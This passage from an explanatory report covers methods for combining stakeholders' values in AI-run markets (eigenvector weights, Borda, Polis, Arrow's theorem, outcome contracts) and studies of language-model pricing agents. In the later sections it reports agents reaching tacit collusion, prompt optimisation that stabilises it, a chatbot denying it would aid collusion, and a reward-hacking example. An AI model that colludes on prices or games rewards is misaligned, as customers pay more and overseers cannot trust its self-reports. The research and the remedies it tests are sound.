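| Fuel use | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.136 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of numbers *v* that satisfies

*M* × *v* = λ × *v*

for the largest possible λ. To find it, start with equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale the result so that it adds up to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing. λ is the factor by which the matrix then stretches them.

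If the answers fitted together perfectly, λ would equal *n*, the number of criteria. This customer's answers don't quite fit, because 3 times need and twice fuel use imply that speed is 6 times as important as fuel use, not 4. Here λ is 3.018. Saaty's consistency check turns the excess into an index and divides it by the average index of randomly filled matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three criteria:

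consistency ratio = [(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)] / 0.58 = 0.009 / 0.58 ≈ 0.016

The customer's ratio is well below the usual limit of 0.10. Someone who preferred speed to need, need to fuel use, and fuel use to speed, each by a factor of 3, would get a ratio of 1.15 and should look at the questions again.

The check catches carelessness and confusion, but a consistent answer can still be a poor measure of what someone wants. For instance, treating "strongly more" as 5 times is only a convention. The method also doesn't settle whom to count. To combine several people's answers, analysts usually take the geometric mean of their comparisons, which keeps the reciprocals in the matrix correct. When speed and need are the only criteria, the customers' 0.7 is a ratio of 7 to 3, the couriers' 0.3 is 3 to 7, and the restaurants' 0.5 is 1 to 1. The combined weight is 0.604 when counting persons, so A wins,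 but 0.50 when counting groups, so B wins.

### Points from rankings

The Borda count, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, needs nothing but rankings. WeBuildAI, a project on distributing food donations, used it to combine participants' priorities. With *m* options, each person gives *m* − 1 points to their first choice, *m* − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last:

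points for an option = the sum, over all persons, of (*m* − the option's rank on that person's list)

With just A and B, this is a majority vote, and A wins by 70 to 30. Now suppose that couriers C and D are free as well. They have been as short of work as B but are a little slower. If the 100 people rank all four using their own values of *w*, the result is:

| Courier | Speed | Need | Customers' ranking | Couriers' and restaurants' ranking | Points |
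|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 1st | 4th | 210 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2nd | 1st | 230 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.80 | 3rd | 2nd | 130 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.80 | 4th | 3rd | 30 |

B wins, although 70 people still prefer A to B and nobody would choose C or D. There is a case for this result, since 30 people put A last and nobody puts B lower than second. But the rule also encourages cheating. On an online shop that ranked products this way, a seller could list near-copies of its own product to push a rival down the lists of people who already disliked the rival.

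### Agreement across groups

Polis, an online discussion tool, offers a different way to protect minorities. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software then sorts people into groups that voted alike, whatever their jobs or ages, and gives each statement a group-aware consensus score. For each group it calculates

agreement = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

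and then it multiplies the groups' figures together. The added 1 and 2 pull the figure towards one half when few people have voted, so that three votes can't make a group look unanimous.

Suppose Polis finds two groups, of 70 and 30 people. In the larger group 63 people agree with "Send the fastest courier", and in the smaller group 6 do, or 69 percent overall. Its score is 64/72 × 7/32 = 0.19. For "Nobody should wait an hour for work", the numbers are 42 and 24, or 66 percent overall, and the score is 43/72 × 25/32 = 0.47. The second statement ranks far higher because multiplying the two groups' fractions gives a low score to any statement that either group strongly opposes.

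Anthropic, an AI company, used this score to pick principles for a chatbot in its Collective Constitutional AI project. For a delivery platform, it is better at finding common ground than at setting *w*. The score favours statements that offend nobody, such as "nobody should wait an hour", which leaves open how much slower other deliveries may be to prevent such waits. Each group has the same power whatever its size, so the result depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. The software might treat a few dozen people who coordinated their votes as a separate group, which would give them something close to a veto.

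### What the impossibility theorems rule out

B's victory in the Borda count is an example of a general problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent collective ranking. He added two conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too, and the collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count failed the second condition because C and D affected the result. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the result follows one particular person's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

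Majority voting fails in another way, because it doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose customers, couriers and restaurants have one vote each. Customers rank the options A, B, C; couriers rank them B, C, A; and restaurants rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to another.

Consulting people is still useful, because every workable rule gives up one of Arrow's conditions and a platform can choose which. Borda gives up the condition that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This may matter less to a platform that controls its own list of couriers. The theorem also applies only to rankings. Averaging the weights uses information about how much people care, and A stays ahead of B however many other couriers are added. However, averaging assumes that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's.

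Arrow's theorem also doesn't justify leaving the choice to experts. An engineer who ranks couriers separately by speed, need and fuel use, then tries to merge the rankings, faces the same impossibility result, with criteria in place of voters. An engineer who decides alone can satisfy Arrow's other conditions but violates the one that rules out a dictator.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result in the 1970s about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options could win under such a rule, and the rule is not a dictatorship, then in some situation a person does better by lying about their preferences. In the Borda example, eleven of the seventy customers could switch the order to A by moving B to the bottom of their lists, which would leave B with 208 points and A with 210.

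The theorem doesn't show that such chances are common, or that people know enough about others' votes to use them. Payments can also avoid the theorem's result, as the payment rule in the spectrum auction did for owners with one station. But averages of reported weights are easy to manipulate. If the twenty couriers answer 0 instead of 0.3, the average over persons drops to 0.54 and B gets the order.

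The median resists this kind of exaggeration. A courier who wants 0.3 can't lower a median of 0.7 by asking for 0. When people are choosing a single weight and each prefers values closer to their own ideal, the median also beats every alternative in a majority vote, so there are no cycles. But it gives minorities little influence. If 70 out of 100 participants are customers who want 0.7, the median stays at 0.7 whatever the other 30 ask for.

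*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a review of research on AI and changing preferences, points to formal models in which no single objective can satisfy all stakeholders. Even two couriers who want the same order cannot both be satisfied. The theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite assume a fixed list of voters, so they cannot settle whether seventy customers should outweigh twenty couriers.

### Thick models of value

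All of these methods start from preferences, which some researchers think is the basic mistake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the use of preferences in AI research: that they represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to markets, and counts kidney exchanges, school-choice systems and social media feeds that maximise engagement among the products of the preference-based approach.

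Edelman and colleagues mainly object that a preference doesn't show where it came from. A customer who taps "fastest delivery" may have a hungry child to feed or may just have accepted the default. Economists have tried to clean up such data by excluding some choices, such as those people make under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody then has to decide which choices to exclude, which requires a view of what is good for people. Preferences also leave out reasons, so a serious disagreement about fairness looks like a difference in taste.

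Written principles have the opposite fault, because people can put almost anything in them. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. People also tend to write slogans, which may reflect their political side more than their values.

A thick model of value is a structured description of why a value matters and how it relates to other values and to social practices. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. They describe four ways to provide this structure: restrict what values can be about, tie them to real practices, test whether they hold up from several points of view, or require each new value to improve on an older one.

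Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would consider when choosing a reply. Some people who began by citing the Bible came to focus on whether the girl had trusted mentors to consult. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and the outcome were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is a high figure for such a divisive subject, but the participants' incomes did not depend on the outcome.

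On a delivery platform, interviews like these might show that many customers who ask for speed mainly want to know when the food will arrive. Better time estimates would then satisfy them, and *w* could fall with little loss to them. That would be an improvement over asking for a number. The platform would still need a weight to settle any remaining conflict, and a graph built from everyone's judgments would again contain far more customers than couriers.

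The definition of a value can also bias the result. In one version of the approach, interviewers should leave out aims that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, an example from Edelman and colleagues. Most couriers work for money, so their aim could be left out unless an interviewer asked what the money was for. Rent or a child's schooling might then count, but customers would not have to justify wanting dinner in the same way. Whoever writes the definition has a good deal of power, and an organised group could learn to phrase its demands to fit it. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

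*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) nevertheless recommends the idea to regulators as a way to separate impulsive preferences from considered commitments. *Position* (2026) instead prefers a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, with room for different values beyond it. A pay floor that no vote can remove would fit that model. Such a floor is easier to check than a theory of what makes work meaningful, but it gives little guidance on which of two couriers should get an order when both are above it.

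### Paying suppliers for measured benefit

Joe Edelman also co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that wants to put values directly into contracts. The institute's June 2025 paper *Market Intermediaries* argues that firms sell hours and subscriptions because these are easy to measure, while customers want results, which are hard to measure. An AI-run intermediary would represent many customers at once, find out what they hoped to gain, and pay suppliers according to how much of it the customers received.

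The proposal uses car repair as an example. An assessor asks drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good, and later checks what they got. A bundler groups drivers with similar needs. A contract builder collects bids from repair shops, each with a floor price and a ceiling price. A central mechanism then uses the bids and the shops' past results to assign the groups of drivers to shops. Financing covers the shops while they wait to be paid.

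Suppose a shop bids a floor of $200 and a ceiling of $500, and the assessor scores the benefit from 0 to 1. A simple contract would pay

payment = floor + (ceiling − floor) × measured benefit

so a score of 0.8 earns the shop $440. It is a close relative of the linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the value produced and is perhaps the simplest form of performance pay, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) studies linear contracts with a middleman: a client who can't reach the workers directly pays an intermediary α × λ when an outcome worth λ occurs, where α is a share between 0 and 1. In that model the client can see which outcome occurred and knows what it is worth. The institute's intermediary would have to find out both.

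That makes the assessor the most important part of the scheme and the most tempting to corrupt. The institute acknowledges that shops might bribe customers for false reviews. In the example, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth $120 to the shop, so it would still gain $70 after paying a $50 bribe. The institute treats a wide gap between floor and ceiling as a sign that a shop is confident of doing good work, but a shop confident of buying good reviews would also offer a wide gap. Customers also have a reason to understate the benefit if doing so lowers what they pay.

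As safeguards, the institute proposes that intermediaries be audited nonprofits, compete for users and publish how they assess. These measures would make it harder for an intermediary to cheat, but they offer less protection against a shop and a customer who agree on a false report. AI may help less than the institute hopes. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) favours paying AI agents by results, but warns that evaluation, which AI systems often do, is generally noisy and costly. The paper does support the case for bundling customers, since only buyers with market power could negotiate payment by results in a market with few AI suppliers.

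Performance contracts already work in some trades. Airlines pay for maintenance by the hours an aircraft can fly, and some health insurers pay providers according to patients' health. The institute notes that such deals depend on outcomes that are easy to quantify and cheap to check. It cites work by Milgrom and a fellow economist, Bengt Holmström, which argues that when monitoring costs too much, people shift their effort back to whatever is easy to measure. One reader added that suppliers often don't control the outcome. A gym, for example, can't make its members exercise. Similarly, a courier paid according to customers' satisfaction could lose pay because a restaurant was slow.

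In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman described grouping 10,000 users of an AI assistant and paying its maker more if they learned or grew as they had hoped. When Rutt pressed him about agents that lie, Edelman agreed that reputation systems and ways of vouching for people were necessary, but said that many others were already working on them. A working intermediary would need those protections from the day it began to move money, though a research group may reasonably leave their development to others.

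In its funding proposal, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test the idea in small trials of 12 to 20 people, then in a trial of 200 in which an AI system would spend $20,000. *LLM Market Intermediaries*, an undated version of the plan, would give each participant $100 for social events, pay organisers only if participants report a meaningful and positive experience, and compare the results with those of a control group who spend their own money. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because people may enjoy an evening more when someone else pays. Organisers would also have a reason to coax good reports out of participants. The funding proposal lists the risk that a group of 200 would contain none of the bad actors who might ruin the scheme at a larger scale.

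The Meaning Alignment Institute has not reported results from the pilot in its published posts. In August 2025, *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to try an app that suggests activities for friends, and said that a contracting system would follow once the app worked well. Those contracts would show whether paying for benefit changes what suppliers do. As of April 2026, the institute had listed no later post about the project.

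### Equal budgets and shared missions

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to avoid having an outsider measure how much each user benefits. Each user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their AI agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his envy test, and is fair in his sense, if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

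Suppose couriers A and B each get 100 credits to bid for shifts and can work one shift. A values the Friday shift at 80 credits and the Sunday shift at 30. B values them at 60 and 50. If Friday sells for 40 and Sunday for 20, A takes Friday and has 60 credits left, while B takes Sunday and has 80 left. A values A's shift and leftover credits at 140 in total and B's at 110, while B values B's at 130 and A's at 120, so neither envies the other.

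Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make agents equally good at bidding. If winners pay what they bid, and B's less capable agent bids the full 50 for Sunday, B ends up with a bundle worth 100 and would rather have A's. People without agents get nothing unless someone provides for them separately. The scheme also rewards fake identities, since a person with three accounts has three budgets. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, based either on vouching by people already verified or on biometric checks such as iris scans. Couriers who already rent accounts from one another might get round these checks too.

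Giving each person an equal budget also means deciding whom to count. If the 100 people in the survey each had 100 credits to bid over how the platform assigns orders, customers would hold 7,000 of the 10,000 credits. If the credits were instead split equally among the groups, each courier would have three and a half times as many as each customer. Neither method accounts for need, since a courier who is behind on rent gets no more credits than one who isn't.

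*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions. The experiment has the narrower goal of solving hard problems in fields such as mathematics and chip design, where checking a contribution is often easier than judging whether a division of work is fair.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider "mission economies", in which markets of AI agents work towards a public goal, such as slowing climate change, and the agents earn virtual currency for progress. They think a specific mission may be an easier target than people's values in general, because there may be fundamental limits to how far one system can combine diverse views. But they assume that society has already agreed on the mission through a proper democratic process, and reaching that agreement is most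 of the difficulty. They cite critics who say existing missions oversimplify their goals, rely on top-down control, involve too few kinds of stakeholders, pick winners and cause unintended harm.

Unlike an auction with equal budgets, a mission needs someone to measure progress. Suppose a city wants cleaner food delivery and pays agents for every order they move from a car to a bicycle. An agent could assign orders to cars first and then switch them, collecting a reward each time without reducing car use. Tomašev and colleagues name this behavior, known as reward hacking, as a risk. The city could instead pay for a fall in total emissions, but then it would have to work out how much of the fall each agent had caused and how much was due to fewer orders that week.

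## Experiments with AI agents that set prices and trade

A firm that uses an AI agent to set prices states its goals in a prompt, the written instructions the agent works from. Researchers can change one sentence of the prompt, rerun the same market and compare the prices, which nobody can do with a real city's couriers and customers. Most of these experiments look for collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level. The agents can't talk to each other, so collusion here refers to high prices that they reach without an agreement.

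### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents sell rival products for 300 rounds. Both agents ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that had done best in a trial with a single seller. Each agent sets a price in every round, and a formula then works out its sales:

sales = 100 × *A* / (*A* + *B* + 1)

Here *A* is e raised to the power 4 × (2 − the agent's own price), and *B* is the same expression with the rival's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make. An agent sees both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds but only its own sales and profits. It doesn't have the formula, and nobody tells it that its rival is a computer. Because the agent keeps no memory between rounds, it writes notes on its plans and insights, which go into its next prompt.

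The two benchmarks are the competitive price, $1.47, and the monopoly price, $1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose. At $1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and each makes about $22 a round. At $1.92, each makes about $34. The monopoly price is hard to sustain because each seller has a reason to undercut it. A seller that drops to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92 makes about $41 that round and leaves the rival with $20. But if the rival responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the first seller gains $7 once and then makes about $11 less in every later round than if both had stayed at $1.92.

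Both prompts instructed the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, repeated that profit was the goal and ruled out actions that undermine profitability. The second, the volume prompt, allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data and added that pricing below the competitor typically sells more.

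Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. With the volume prompt, the average price was $1.69, 15 percent above the competitive price and nearly halfway to the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

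The volume prompt's remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, the agents said yes all 20 times. The remark therefore seems to matter more for its emphasis than for its information. But the prompts also differ in what they say about risk and about when to settle on a strategy, so the experiment can't show which phrase changed the agents' behavior.

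When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and its rival the volume prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more than the other. A firm therefore can't assume that choosing the profit prompt will earn it more.

Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. The prompt included a true statement about bidding, which in 12 runs was that lower bids mean lower payments and in another 12 was that higher bids win more often. Agents given the first statement often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5 percent of it. Agents given the second statement bid almost the full value and made 0.6 percent, so nearly all the money went to the auctioneer.

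GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt 21 times on GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79. They did not repeat the volume prompt, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.

### Notes about price wars

The agents' notes may help explain why they rarely cut prices. Fish and colleagues found that only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were so rare, the researchers tested whether they affect prices at all. They went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 4 cents, or roughly 5 percent of the monopoly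 markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The swap also deleted the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain both the rise and the fall.

Actual retaliation was mild. With the profit prompt, a seller charged about 1 cent less after its rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous round. With the volume prompt, it charged about a fifth of a cent less. These averages come from the later, calmer rounds and may understate the response to a sudden deep cut. Still, they suggest that the agents' plans did more to keep prices up than any punishment they experienced.

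If concern about later price wars keeps prices high, an agent that cares less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the volume prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Over 12 runs the average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without the addition, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. Someone who states a goal clearly in a prompt may therefore not get the behaviour it implies. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one meant to play it down, led the model to write about it more.

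### Sellers that differ from each other

In those experiments the two sellers usually had the same model and the same prompt, but real competitors are seldom so alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. They ran each combination 10 times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

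One of the features was patience. The prompt gave each agent a number, δ, for how much next round's profit counts compared with this round's. In a simplified model of the market, Keppo and colleagues show that a high price can last only if both sellers have a δ of at least

(profit from cutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

With the profits above, the threshold is (41 − 34) / (41 − 22), or a little under 0.4. A seller with a δ of 0.95 should therefore keep its price up, and one with a δ of 0 should cut it. The threshold is higher if the rival may not notice a cut, rising to nearly 0.6 when the chance of detection is 50 percent.

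| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one older learning program | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2 to 8% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
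| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The older program uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from earlier research on collusion. Its price kept fluctuating despite the language model's steady pricing, and the two never settled on a common price. The lower price in the table comes from runs in which the program had stopped learning, and the higher one from runs in which it continued to learn.

The figures for three or more sellers make competition look more effective than it was. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. Under the same demand formula, it is about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five. Three sellers charged $2.00, the price a monopolist owning all three would choose. With five sellers, the lowest price at the end was still about 15 percent above the competitive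 price.

Keppo and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, with five runs per combination. Differences between sellers again lowered prices, but from a much higher starting point. The average price was $2.31 with two patient agents, $2.00 when one was short-sighted, and $2.09 when one lacked the rival's past prices. Even the lower averages are above the monopoly price, so regulators may not be able to rely on differences between firms to protect customers.

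The prompt set profit as the goal, but sellers earned only slightly more at high prices than they would have under competition. At $2.31, which is 57 percent above the competitive price, so many customers buy nothing that each seller makes about $24 a round.

### An instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price for two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above the $1 cost of each unit. Prices also fell to about cost when one agent was short-sighted. When one agent did not have its rival's past prices, the average fell only to $1.44, close to the competitive price. Two short-sighted agents charged about $1.05 even without the instruction, so their prices are weak evidence of its effect.

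This instruction had the largest effect of any in the pricing experiments, but it pushed prices too low. At $1.04 a seller makes about $2 a round, roughly a tenth of what it would make under ordinary competition. Few firms could pay their rent on that, and few would choose the instruction. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to add it and that outsiders may not be able to verify that they have.

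Asking a model about its intentions does not replace testing it. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers if it helped set prices. It replied that it would not, and called price coordination illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. A merchant could get this answer, use the model in good faith, and still end up charging high prices alongside competitors who had done the same.

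### Prompts that software rewrites

Firms increasingly let software improve their prompts, so the final version may be one that no person wrote. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested this kind of automated revision with GPT-5.2. Two agents sold rival products in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another language model then read the records and revised the agents' shared prompt. After three such revisions, Tian tested the final prompt in four new markets.

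With the starting prompt, prices were already above the competitive level, but they fluctuated, and one seller often made more profit than the other. With the revised prompt, prices were steadier and profits more even. Each seller's profit also moved significantly closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03), though total profit did not change significantly. The revised prompt had the same advantages in the new markets.

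The final prompt advises the agent to keep a steady discount relative to its rival, avoid matching the rival's price exactly, and stop testing higher prices after a couple of poor results. A sales manager might give the same advice, and the prompt never mentions collusion. But when both sellers follow this advice, their prices tend to move together.

Both agents used the same prompt, and the software revised it to raise their combined profit, which made coordination easier than it would be between independent firms. The case is realistic because rival firms sometimes buy software from the same supplier, but Tian's result doesn't show that separately improved prompts would lead to steadier collusion.

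### A warning, damages and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to bring prices down. It first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, with 21 runs for each prompt. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, though 95 percent of its runs stayed below the monopoly price. With the volume prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

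Garra's first remedy was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a charge based on expected antitrust damages, which reduced the profit that the agent saw:

profit after damages = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the market's average price, and the overcharge grew as long as a seller stayed above the competitive level. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not this formula. The third remedy was a new seller that picked random prices around $1.47. It took some of the customers without trying to undercut anyone, and this lowered the competitive price for the two agents to about $1.38.

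Garra ran each remedy seven times with each prompt:

| Remedy | Profit prompt | Volume prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| New seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, and the damages removed most of it. The difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under any of the remedies, but with only seven runs each, this is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared. Under the warning, the profit prompt still led to prices 13 cents higher on average. Garra calls the effects exploratory.

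The new seller lowered prices most, but a regulator can't easily create a competitor. Garra also points out that pushing prices below the competitive level may not be a good aim, since it might put too much pressure on firms. Damages would not change the number of firms, but the simulated regulator calculated them from a competitive price it knew exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate that price from incomplete data, and the firms would probably dispute the estimate.

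Garra's warning had a much smaller effect than the instruction in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. This could be because the models were different or because the messages were. Garra told the agents that someone was watching, while Keppo and colleagues told theirs to avoid collusion. Separating these two explanations would require testing both messages on both models.

### Agents that trade for their owners

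Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods, whereas the pricing experiments simulated customers with a formula. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, its AI model, interviewed them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system for a week, without consulting the employees.

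Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned only after a survey that run A was the real one. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

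Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Opus sellers were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. On the 44 items that each model sold once across the two mixed runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

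Anthropic also estimated the effect on each side of a deal, using all 782 transactions from the four runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to a Haiku buyer than if Haiku sold it to an Opus buyer, which is a large gap given the median price of $12. Anthropic acknowledges that it assigned the models at random but not the deals the agents made. If Opus was better at finding promising trades, the figures may overstate its skill at haggling.

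Negotiating style seemed to matter much less. Some participants wanted their agent to be friendly to colleagues, while others told it to bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The difference was not significant after Anthropic adjusted for asking price.

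The instructions may still have had an effect. An asking price is an instruction too, and it seems to have affected results more than tone did, though people who asked for more may have owned better things. Participants also chose their own style, so Anthropic could not compare the same person's agent with and without it. And 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic cites a study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

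Participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

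A market that relied on complaints to reveal unfair treatment would have missed this gap, because someone who sells a bike for $38 has no reason to complain unless they know that another agent could have got $65. Finding the gap required comparing results across markets, which only the organiser could do. Couriers with weaker agents on a delivery app would have the same difficulty, and the operator might be the only one with records showing that they were losing money.

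One trade shows the limits of the interviews. An agent judged its owner's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, because their short conversation had not revealed that he owned it.

Participants also had unusually little reason to cheat. They were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, they traded with colleagues they would see again, and Anthropic supplied the money. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service, but people who distrust AI agents or can't afford to lose $27 on a bike might well answer differently. The price gap between the models is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the models were randomly assigned, but its size could change considerably in a market with professional traders.

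### Instructions, capability and rules compared

An agent's capability, its instructions and the market's rules affect different outcomes. In Project Deal, a more capable agent gained money for its owner at the other trader's expense. Keppo and colleagues found a similar gap when they paired a large model with a small one. In the run they describe in detail, the large model ended up charging about $1.75 and the small one about $1.80. At those prices, the demand formula gives the large model's owner about $34 a round and the small model's owner about $30. Both owners earned far more than they would have under competition, at customers' expense. Giving everyone an equally good agent would address the gap between traders, but two equally capable selling agents can still keep prices high.

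Models also differ in ways other than capability. With the same volume prompt, the average price was $1.69 on GPT-4 and $1.40 on DeepSeek-V3.1. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient agents charged $1.80 on one model and $2.31 on the other. These gaps are about as large as the effect of changing the prompt, so a prompt that keeps prices low on one model may not do so after the model is upgraded.

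Some instructions barely changed prices, while others cut them by more than half. Instructions that changed the agent's goal or set a limit, such as a δ of 0 or an order not to collude, usually had large effects, and those that changed its manner had little. There were exceptions: the remark that earlier profit is better concerned the goal but had no effect on prices, and a few words about profitability raised them considerably. Testing a prompt is therefore a better way to predict its effect than reading it.

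Rules have the advantage of applying to every seller, while each firm controls its own prompt and can change it overnight without telling anyone. A regulator can also see how many sellers there are and try to control who gets competitors' price data. But rules don't always lower prices more than prompts do. In Garra's experiment, both rule changes lowered prices more than the warning did. With two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini, however, the order not to collude cut the price from $2.31 to $1.04, while denying one of them its rival's past prices cut it only to $2.09. The effects depend on the specific instruction and rule, so it is too early to rank the two approaches in general.

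The simulated markets also leave out much of what would limit or worsen the problem in practice. Costs never change, customers follow a fixed formula, and no manager steps in when sales collapse. A real firm might have noticed that a price of $2.31 was earning it almost nothing extra. But real agents may also be able to message each other, and Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used messages to collude.

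These studies vary what the instructions say but not who writes them, which is their main gap on the question of who should choose a market's goals. Economists and computer scientists wrote the pricing prompts, apart from those that Tian's software revised. Project Deal's participants instructed their own agents, but Anthropic decided everything else, including the equal budgets and the rule that agents could not check with their owners. An experiment could ask engineers, couriers and customers to write separate instructions for the same simulated delivery app, then compare the resulting pay, fees and waiting times. Each group would need to test its draft before settling on it, because few people would guess how a seemingly harmless line, such as one telling an agent not to undermine profitability, affects prices.

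## Deployed systems: allocating donated organs

The American system for allocating donated organs has a long public record, which simulated markets lack. Patients, donors, surgeons and officials have argued over its formula since 2003, and the documents show who asked for what, which rule they got and some of what happened afterward.

### A market without prices

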